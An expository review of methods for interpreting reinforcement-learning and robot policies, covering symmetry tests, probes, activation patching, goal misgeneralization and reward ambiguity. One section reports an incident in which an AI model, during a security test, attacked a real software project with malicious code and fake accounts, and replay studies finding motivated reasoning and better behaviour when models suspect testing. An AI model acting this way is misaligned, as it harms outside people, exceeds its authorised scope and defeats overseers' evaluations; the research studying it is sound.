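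The two algorithms also collect data differently. DQN learns from a store of old experience, and PPO learns from fresh runs of its current policy. To test whether this caused the difference in how they group states, Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from fresh runs like PPO. They trained all three on a smaller version of the maze, and Deep SARSA grouped states by symmetry, as DQN did. The learning objective therefore seems to matter more than the source of the data.

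DQN may still have learned the value of each state rather than the symmetry itself. As Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge, both would group the states of this maze in the same way, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. For two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing the video game Pong, they had no exact list of equivalent states, so they compared mirrored pairs instead. Again, only DQN's activations were more similar for mirrored pairs than for other pairs, though the effect was weaker in Pong.

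The difference may affect how well each algorithm transfers between games. DQN usually learned a new Atari game faster after training on another one with a similar mirror symmetry, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN clearly failed in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. These results average only three training runs, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetric activations and transfer as a correlation. To test whether the link is causal, they suggest training PPO with an added incentive to represent the symmetry.

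A network can have a symmetry even when the similarity is low. Suppose one unit in a layer is active when the ball is on the left and another when it is on the right. Mirroring the scene changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, or −1 after subtracting their average. Yet the layer is perfectly equivariant, because mirroring the scene swaps the two activations, and a controller that has to sweep left in one scene and right in the other needs something like this. The method detects invariant activations and can miss equivariant ones. To find those, Halvagal and colleagues propose fitting a matrix that maps the activations for each state to those for its mirror image, but they leave this to future work.

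High similarity can mislead as well. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the next layer depends on only the second number, the two states lead to opposite actions.

### Requested objects that a probe can name and the robot does not fetch

A probe is a classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, adds a constant b and picks the class with the highest score in Wh + b. A probe differs from the discriminator of the earlier sections, which classifies recorded trajectories.

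Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, used probes to study why robots fetch the wrong object. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. The models were π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict video, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows which object the robot approached or tried to handle:

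| Setting | Model | Requested object | Object from the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The models still used the text to some extent. On the same simulated tasks, π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of runs with the normal instruction, 96.6% when random nouns replaced the objects in the instruction, and 64.9% when a random sentence replaced the whole instruction. On the tasks where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, these rates were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%.

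Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to identify the requested object. They used 60 simulated cases, ten scenes with six requests each, and averaged each layer's activations over the words of the instruction. The probes were almost always right, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on the robot tasks. A complete loss of the object's name from these activations therefore cannot explain why the models fail to fetch the right object.

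That is a modest conclusion, and the probe's task was easy. Every instruction has the same wording apart from the object's name, and each of the ten objects appears in six of the 60 cases. A held-out case will usually have the same instruction as several training cases, so the probe only has to detect words that the network has just received.

Other measurements suggest that those words had little influence. When each input is weighted by the attention it receives, the instruction contributed 25.6% to 27.9% of what reached π0.5's action generator in the LIBERO simulations, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on the two-armed RoboTwin tasks. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object had similar activations. Afterwards, activations in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues stress that these results do not establish what caused the failures.

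Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report a similar gap. Their probes identified the type of instruction, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of five vision-language-action models. Yet π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction told it not to. They conclude that the models encode the instruction but act on it only when the scene leaves the goal open. This is too strong for some of their models. On the tasks with different objects, where the scene identifies the task, an empty instruction reduced π0.5's success from 91.0% to 31.6%, and SmolVLA's from 89.2% to zero in 500 runs.

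### Why a successful probe does not show use

Research on language had already shown that a probe's success is weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they used only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on one of these networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Chance was 50%.

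Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, but it was still the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. They also built an artificial task on strings of letters, in which only the first letter mattered, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a c, though smaller networks retained less of this useless information. By the same reasoning, a controller trained in front of walls of random colours may well carry the colour through its layers even though the colour is useless for its task.

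Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a further problem with probes, which may rely on more than the property they have learned to predict. Suppose a layer describes each scene by two numbers. The first is 1 for a white wall and −1 for a green one, and the second is 1 if the ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. In the analyst's data, the ball is always on the left in front of a white wall and on the right in front of a green one. A probe for wall colour could use the first number alone and never make a mistake. However, standard training methods favour the boundary that is furthest from the nearest examples. Every example is at a distance of 1 from the boundary if the probe uses only the first number, and √2 (about 1.41) if it gives both numbers equal weight, so the probe comes to depend on the ball's position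 as well.

Kumar and colleagues prove that it is enough for the correlation to hold among the examples closest to the boundary.

This also affects an intervention that was meant to repair probing. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction w from the activations,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether the network's behaviour gets worse. In the example, w is (1, 1), and the activations for a white wall with the ball on the left, also (1, 1), become (0, 0). A policy that steers by the ball alone would now fail, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the colour.

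### Control tasks, interventions and the discriminator

A control task tests whether the probe is too powerful. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on random labels, as a control. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the control probe's accuracy on the random ones. Selectivity can differ greatly between tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed vectors inside six language models for the colour of an object and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses. Every probe scored at least 82%, but the control probes did as well or better. The data contained only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning just the list of colours. On another task, in which the answer was a word's broader category, the probes for two of the models scored at least 93% and their controls no more than 20%.

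Control tasks don't answer Ravichander and colleagues' objection, because the networks in that study did encode the tense. High selectivity is evidence that the information is in the activations, but testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation pattern with a few features from a large set. Removing the features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. The model therefore seems not to use many of the features that a probe relies on.

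*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, accepts the criticism and recommends probes mainly for generating hypotheses that interventions then test. It advises against using probes to claim that a model uses a property, or relying on them alone to judge a model's safety. It also warns that low accuracy doesn't show that a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it. An analyst who only needs to detect misbehaviour, however, doesn't need to know whether the model uses the signal that the probe picks up. Simple probes have very reliably detected a language model's hidden, trigger-activated misbehaviour.

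A discriminator that scores 50% does not show that the policy ignores the transformation, because a better classifier or a larger test set might have found a difference. A probe that scores 95% does not show that the policy uses the property either. Each accuracy measures only what one classifier can extract from the data it receives. A probe can recover the wall's colour perfectly even from a policy whose actions are fully invariant to it, because the probe reads layers before the action, and those layers can still encode the colour.

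### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching tests more directly whether the network uses the information in its activations. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and stores the donor's activations. They then rerun the recipient with some of its activations replaced by the donor's, let the remaining layers compute the action, and compare it with the recipient's original action.

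*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this to π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In each of them, a backbone network processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, reads the backbone's layers and generates the movement. In the recipient run, an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. A patch that makes the arm reach to the right could have transferred the name of the requested object, the layout of the scene or the target's location. Three donor runs distinguish these possibilities:

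| Donor run | If the patch transfers the object's name | If it transfers the layout | If it transfers the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positions swapped, asks for the banana | reach changes | reach changes | no change |
| B: same scene, asks for the banana | reach changes | no change | reach changes |
| C: positions swapped, asks for the apple | no change | reach changes | reach changes |

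In donor A, for example, the banana is on the left, so the target is in the same place as in the recipient run. Transferring only the name "banana" would send the arm to the right, towards the banana in the recipient run.

The effect of a patch is the share of the way that it moves the arm's path towards the path to the other object,

E = (τ_patch − τ_o) · (τ_ref − τ_o) / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²,

where τ_o is the original path, τ_patch the patched one and τ_ref the path when the instruction names the other object. If the arm originally ends 20 cm to the left, the other object lies 20 cm to the right and the patched arm ends 10 cm to the right, then E is 30/40, or 0.75. All runs start from the same random noise.

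Patching most connections between the backbone and the action expert had little effect. In MolmoBot, patching only the connection at layer 24 gave an E of more than 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. The other two models also had a narrow band of influential layers. In all three models, only donors B and C changed the reach. With donor A, E never exceeded 0.022 in absolute value, which fits the column for the target's location.

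This is an invariance inside the network. The signal that reaches the action expert has the same effect whichever object the instruction names, as long as the target is in the same place. Patching the whole connection could also give a zero for donor A if the expert received the name and the layout separately and combined them itself, because the patch replaces both. Patches of only the image positions or only the noun in those layers rule this out, since they changed the reach by at most 0.05 with donor A and by 0.42 to 0.88 with B and C. In earlier layers, the same kinds of patch showed that the image positions carry the layout and the noun carries the object's name.

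The evidence comes from 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the first moment of each run, so it provides little evidence about grasping. To test whole tasks, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* also trained a version of MolmoBot with only the three of its 36 connections around layer 24. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated runs, against 46.9% for the full model. An existing model that kept only one connection and received some further training succeeded in 44.5% of runs when the connection was at layer 24, and in 17.8% when it was at layer 12, which is outside the band.

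Replacing every activation in a layer gives the donor's action, provided that nothing bypasses the layer, so it has no effect on an invariant policy at any depth. Replacing only some of the activations can still change the action. Suppose a network computes its action as u₁ − u₂, where u₁ is the ball's position plus a number for the wall's colour, and u₂ is the same number for the colour. The colour numbers cancel, so the policy is invariant. If the analyst patches only u₁ from a run with a different wall colour, the action changes because u₁ and u₂ now contain numbers for different colours, which they never do in a normal run. The policy is still invariant, but its invariance depends on the two paths staying in balance, which an engineer may want to know before changing either of them.

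### Replaying another task's activations

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole runs. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them step by step while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task's movements rather than its own task's in 99.6% of steps, over 1,968 pairs of tasks. This figure excludes steps where the action resembled both tasks about equally, which were rare for π0.5 but made up 60% of steps for another model, X-VLA. The robot followed the recorded task less often with SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). Random changes of the same size to the activations had no such effect.

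On a real arm, inserting activations recorded during block stacking overrode an instruction to put a plush toy in a bowl in all 26 trials. Inserting the plush-toy activations overrode the instruction to stack blocks in 18 of 26. Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and in all 50 trials the arm went to where the object had been during the recording. They conclude that the activations contain a movement towards fixed coordinates rather than a general idea of the task, and offer this as the reason small displacements make such robots fail.

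The experiment supports a narrower claim because the patch overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's 18-layer action expert, leaving little computation that could adjust the movement to the new scene. Activations this close to the output should reproduce the recorded movement even if earlier layers locate objects flexibly, and the unpatched policy did go to the displaced object. Patches further from the output, like those on the noun in MolmoAct2, can still redirect the arm to the named object wherever it is in the current scene.

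### Five changes to an instruction

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used patching to find out which changes of wording affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's longer tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction ("right" for "left"), naming an object that was not in the scene, and removing the instruction.

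For each change they ran the model with the altered instruction and restored the activations from the original instruction in one layer of the action expert. The effect of the layer is the resulting change in the model's error,

effect = M(altered run with the original activations restored) − M(altered run),

where M measures how far the model's output is from the one that would reproduce the demonstration. An influential layer makes a large difference.

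Reversed directions had some of the strongest effects, especially in the early layers, and so did the empty instruction. Naming an absent object had little effect, about the same as using a synonym in GR00T and less than changing the verb in π0.5. As with Fei and colleagues' reworded instructions, weak effects could reflect robustness or neglect. A weak effect is desirable for a synonym, but it is hard to say what a good policy should do when the instruction names an absent object, since it cannot carry out the request.

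The strong effect of reversed directions is also ambiguous, because Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the output with the original demonstration. If the instruction changed from left to right, a robot that correctly reached for the right-hand plate would score a large error, and so would one that was confused by the new word. As they point out, the measurements show that the word influences the action. Comparing the output with a matching demonstration for each new instruction would show whether the word influences the action correctly.

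They also compared the activations themselves, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar the inputs are to one another in each set of activations, then how well the two patterns of similarity agree. In GR00T, reversed directions barely changed this score despite their large effect on the action, so an analyst who relied on similar activations would have wrongly concluded that GR00T ignores them. For the other kinds of change, the two measures mostly rose and fell together. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that words for directions lie close together in the network's representation of language, so swapping them moves the activations only slightly, but in a way that strongly affects the action. That would be an example of the (10, 1) and (10, −1) problem. CKA also subtracts the average activation first, so it cannot detect a shift that is the same for every input.

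Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every layer and position. Attribution patching is an approximation that needs less computation. It multiplies the difference between the original and altered activations by the gradient of the error, which gives estimates for all layers from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate relies on the error changing linearly with the activations. Suppose the error is 5 for any activation up to 1 and then falls by one for each further unit. If the altered activation is 0.5 and the original is 3, restoring the original lowers the error by 2. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the approximation predicts no effect.

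In GR00T the approximation worked well, with a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and exact effects. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions in several of π0.5's layers, the estimate was close to zero even though restoring the original activations greatly reduced the error, as in the example. Wulff and Cangelosi mention such a threshold as a possible reason. Their layer-by-layer map of π0.5 comes mostly from the approximation, so only the layers they also patched exactly are safe to interpret. LieGG also uses gradients to search for symmetries in a trained network, and it covers only infinitesimal changes around the chosen inputs.

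Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, who found that π0.5 completed 56.6% of the longer tasks without any instruction and 86.4% with one. A model's action expert can respond to every change of wording while the model still finishes many tasks from the images alone. Neither experiment connects these internal responses to the robot's behaviour. Doing so would require patching the instruction's path during whole runs and counting how often the robot then follows the new instruction.

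## From an invariance to an explanation of the policy's priorities

D'Alonzo and Russell want the symmetries they find to help people understand a policy. They illustrate this by drawing eight starting positions of the pusher that look unrelated. A rotation, a reflection or both can turn each of them into the same position, so D'Alonzo and Russell treat all eight as identical. They write that this representation better communicates to the user "what the RL policy considers important".

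The argument relies on the simplicity prior, an idea from robotics research that only a few properties of the world matter for any given task. If a policy behaves alike in all eight positions, whatever distinguishes them should be among the properties that don't matter, and a display for users can leave it out.

### Merging eight positions into one

To merge positions, the analyst picks one standard version of each scene and transforms every other version into it. With the origin at the arm's base, the standard version can be the one whose target lies between the x axis and the diagonal, so that 0 ≤ y ≤ x. If the target is at (−3, 1) and the ball at (−1, 2), a half turn moves them to (3, −1) and (1, −2), and a reflection in the x axis then moves them to (3, 1) and (1, 2). The other seven versions of this scene end up at the same coordinates.

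This is valid only if the policy has all eight symmetries. Policy 1, which prefers to swing its arm counterclockwise, failed both reflection tests, so the analyst can use only rotations for it. Three quarter-turns bring the target into the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, at (1, 3), with the ball at (2, 1). The mirrored scene, with the target at (3, 1) and the ball at (1, 2), is already in that quadrant and remains a separate case. The eight positions therefore form two groups of four. D'Alonzo and Russell's drawing uses reflections and does not specify a policy. An operator who took it as a description of Policy 1 would miss the one habit that distinguishes Policy 1 from Policy 2 in their results.

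They also suggest that merging can reduce the dimensionality of the state, but these symmetries can't do that. Merging eight positions leaves one eighth as many distinct scenes, and each still takes 14 numbers to describe. Only a continuous symmetry removes a number. In a round pen, for example, the analyst could rotate every scene to put the target on the x axis, so its y coordinate would always be zero. D'Alonzo and Russell's pen is square, and their discriminators detected rotation by a random angle for both trained policies.

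The merged picture also doesn't show which of the eight versions is on the table, which an operator must know to keep clear of the arm. In the standard version the arm has to push the ball right and down, from (1, 2) to (3, 1), but in the actual scene it has to push the ball left and down, from (−1, 2) to (−3, 1).

### From a low accuracy to a priority

Inferring a policy's priorities from a discriminator's score takes three steps. A score near 50% implies that the trajectories are symmetric, symmetric trajectories imply that the policy ignores a feature, and the ignored feature reveals the policy's priorities.

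A weak discriminator can undermine the first step, and a policy that compensates for an asymmetric environment can undermine the second. Even when the policy is symmetric, saying that it "ignores" a feature is often wrong. For example, an equivariant pushing policy uses the ball's side in every action, and the symmetry means only that it handles the two sides in matching ways.

The inference from a policy's symmetries to its priorities is even weaker, and D'Alonzo and Russell's own results show why. The random policy and Policy 2 passed the same tests, with quarter turns, half turns and both reflections all scoring 50%. If these symmetries revealed a policy's priorities, an arm that moves at random would have the same priorities as one trained to push a ball to a target. The symmetries come from the square pen, and any policy without a preferred direction shares them. A careful policy that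 keeps the arm away from the walls could pass these tests, and so could a fast one that bounces the ball off them.

An invariance can at best show that one feature has no influence within the range tested, and it doesn't rank the other features. Beechey and colleagues' method divides the credit for an action among the features an agent observes. Under their nullity axiom, a feature receives zero credit if adding it never changes the result, whichever other features are already known. An invariance test can help to establish that a feature's credit is zero, but it doesn't show how to divide the remaining credit among the others.

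To divide the credit among features, the analyst has to work out what the policy would do if some of them were unknown. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features, and the division depends on which one the analyst chooses. Suppose a controller's push equals the cart's velocity, and position and velocity are always equal in the recordings. Both are currently 1, and both average 0.

- If the analyst fills in an unknown velocity with its average for the known position, position alone already gives the right push. Position and velocity then receive half the credit each.
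- If the analyst fills it in with the overall average, whatever the position, velocity receives all the credit and position none.

Changing the cart's position while holding its velocity fixed would leave the push unchanged, so only the second answer matches the result of this intervention. The first describes which features help predict the action in the recordings. A feature ranking that doesn't specify its method can mislead an operator who wants to know what would happen if the cart were somewhere else.

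Even a correct ranking of what influences single actions doesn't identify the agent's goal. A pusher may respond strongly to the wall because it avoids the wall or because it banks shots off it.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration of this gap comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way.

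No analysis of the training recordings could have revealed this, because an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level would have acted the same way in every recording. A discriminator doesn't help either. If the analyst moves the coin in copies of the recordings, the discriminator can identify the copies by the coin's unusual position, so its success reflects the levels rather than the policy. The analyst has to put the agent in a changed level and watch what it does.

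Moving the coin hardly changes the agent's route, but this invariance is consistent with several aims. The agent might be trying to move right, to reach the wall at the end, or to reach the place where coins usually are. These aims lead to the same behaviour in every level that ends on the right, so telling them apart would take further changes, such as a level that ends on the left.

Training data can determine which goal a policy learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. This suggests that the agents could recognise a coin, but that training had not favoured the coin over the end of the level while both always brought the same reward.

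Later work on a related game shows how arbitrary the resulting preference can be. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents that had learned to find a yellow line were given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They preferred the gem, as if colour mattered more to them than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. The agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference, so an explanation of one trained agent's priorities may not hold for its replacement.

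An agent may also have more than one priority. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese it had learned to find and sometimes to the corner where the cheese had usually been. The researchers concluded that the agent pursues several goals depending on context. They also found eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. "The agent wants the cheese" would therefore be true in only some mazes, as would "the agent wants the corner".

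### Different rewards, same behaviour

In CoinRun, an analyst can separate the two aims by moving the coin. Some differences between aims never show up in behaviour at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for a family of changes to the reward called potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

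r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever Φ is, the optimal policies stay the same.

Take a corridor with three squares: start, middle and end. From the start, the agent can go forward or stay. From the middle, it can go forward to the end, where the run stops, or back to the start. The only reward is 1 for reaching the end, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Now give the middle a potential of 1 and the other two squares a potential of 0:

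| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| middle to end | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| middle back to start | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

The two rewards suggest opposite descriptions of the agent. Under the original, its only goal is to reach the end. The new one gives nothing for reaching the end, but rewards reaching the middle and penalises retreating from it.

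To compare the behaviour, add up the immediate reward and half the value of the best continuation for each action:

| Action | Value under the original reward | Value under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| forward from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stay at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| forward from the middle | 1 | 0 |
| back from the middle | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Going forward is best in both squares under both rewards. Its advantage is also the same under both, 0.25 at the start and 0.75 in the middle, because the new values are the old ones minus the potential of the square. Even an agent that makes mistakes would therefore make them equally often under either reward. For example, if it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value, it goes forward 56% of the time from the start and 68% from the middle.

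This works in general because the added terms cancel along a run. The potential added at one step is subtracted at the next with the same discount, so only the first state's potential remains, and no action can change it.

Symmetry in a policy does not remove the ambiguity about its reward. Suppose the pusher's reward depends only on the distance between ball and target, and we add shaping with a potential equal to the ball's x coordinate. The new reward is asymmetric because it favours moving the ball to the right. But in runs without a fixed end, it has the same optimal policies as the original reward, including an equivariant one. An analyst who finds a perfectly equivariant policy therefore can't conclude that its reward is symmetric.

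In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward. If an agent chooses actions with the exponential rule above, its full policy determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and redistribution of the reward among an action's possible results that keeps their average the same. An optimal agent's policy reveals less, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

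The simplest example of redistribution is an action with two outcomes, such as a push that sends the ball to the left or right corner with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the left corner and 0 for the right average 1, as do rewards of 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so no recording of the agent's choices could distinguish them. If the floor later tilts so that the ball goes left 90% of the time, the push is worth 1.8, 1 or 0.2 respectively, and agents with these rewards may start to behave differently.

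How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Shaping doesn't affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do, even if the dynamics change, because all the rewards in the family lead to the same optimal behaviour. Redistribution doesn't affect these predictions as long as the dynamics stay the same. Both matter for stating the agent's aim in words, such as "it wants to reach the end", because the behaviour fits many such statements equally well. These results also assume that the agent is optimal or makes mistakes according to a known rule. The behaviour of a trained policy that is merely competent is open to even more interpretations.

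### Replaying an attack with added evidence

Language-model agents seem to avoid this problem, because an analyst can ask them about their situation and compare their answers with what they do. A case from July 2026 shows how far this helps. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so one explanation was that it believed they were part of the exercise.

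Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with changed inputs. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary so that it fits in the model's memory. The team produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine levels, from no additions to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each level for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its commands. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person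 and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, the model continued in every run. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one.

The attack rate was invariant to evidence that should have changed it. The replay supports a narrower claim than "the model doesn't care about real people", for several reasons.

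The invariance has a limited range. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Three is still too many, but the drop shows that the summary could influence the model's actions. A rate of 100% can also hide a change in how close the model came to stopping. The replay can't exclude a small effect either, because 25 attacks in 25 runs could plausibly occur even if the true rate were 90%.

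The replay also started from an unusual point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original test runs. The replay continued one of the worst of these from a moment when the model had already chosen its target and written its plan, so it measures how hard the model was to stop at that point, not how often it starts. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replay from a particular point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

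Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation for why the model carried on, meaning that it reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 were arguments for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. If these arguments guided its actions, the model may have carried on because it had convinced itself that nobody would be hurt. That would be a different failure from knowingly accepting the harm, though equally dangerous for the maintainer.

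The team interrupted the runs with all 16 additions after every turn to ask Mythos 5 about the maintainer. The model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, which fits this account. Its answer at the start of a run is therefore a poor guide to what it would say ten turns later. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after reasoning explicitly about harm, but across models this reasoning appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that contained an attack. In many of the other attack runs, the possibility of harm never came up.

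Another explanation is that training taught the model to give good answers to direct questions without teaching it to act on them during long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this possible but can't check it without details of the training. The number of models that show the problem also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where they stated that doing so would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

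A model may also attack because it has noticed that the replay is a simulation. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison for that reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up. Most other models did so in fewer than 10%.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better, which complicates comparisons between generations. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked in the replay, but the team's reading of its reasoning suggests that it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did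 so far more often. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models respect outsiders, or that they behave well when they suspect that someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement to credit to training.

Comparing only the runs in which a model never mentions a test would not settle the question either. A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and these runs may differ from the others in other ways, such as how easy the attack was.

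### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

D'Alonzo and Russell expect symmetries to help an operator, but they report no test of this with users. Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that such a test could easily find no benefit.

The closest warning comes from studies of how well people interpret mathematical statements about behaviour. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether an agent that obeyed a set of rules would stay safe and complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for constraints such as "always stay away from the opponent until you have the flag". Participants were right 45% of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed. They tended to approve the rules whether or not they were adequate, and those who already knew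 formal methods tended to be overconfident. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teaching exercises would help. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither the exercises nor feedback on them made a significant difference. "Equivariant under quarter turns but not under reflections" is also an exact statement that leaves the reader to work out what the policy will do.

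Explanations that show consequences have done better. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people into four groups and measured how well they understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent attended to, one saw bars showing its expected reward by type, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither.

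Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) tested how well people understood an agent's preferences, which is closer to the question of priorities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* presents a method that shows the outcome of the agent's chosen action beside the outcome of a different one. They compared this method with dividing the expected reward into types, and found that people did significantly better when they received both explanations. Both add information that a list of symmetries lacks. The comparison shows a trade-off between two courses of action, and the reward types show what the agent expects to gain from each.

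None of these experiments showed people a policy's symmetries, so we don't yet know whether the merged pusher display would help. A fair test would show one group the merged display, another the same number of ordinary recordings, and a third nothing, and then ask all of them to predict the arm's movement from new starting positions. The test should include mirrored pairs, because a display that wrongly merged them would lead people to predict those movements incorrectly.

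For Policy 1, knowing its counterclockwise habit could help an operator only slightly, even if the habit is real and well established statistically. If 55% of runs sweep counterclockwise and nothing else predicts the direction, an operator who always predicts counterclockwise is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for one who guesses. Detecting this improvement would take hundreds of independent predictions, just as detecting the habit itself takes hundreds of test runs.

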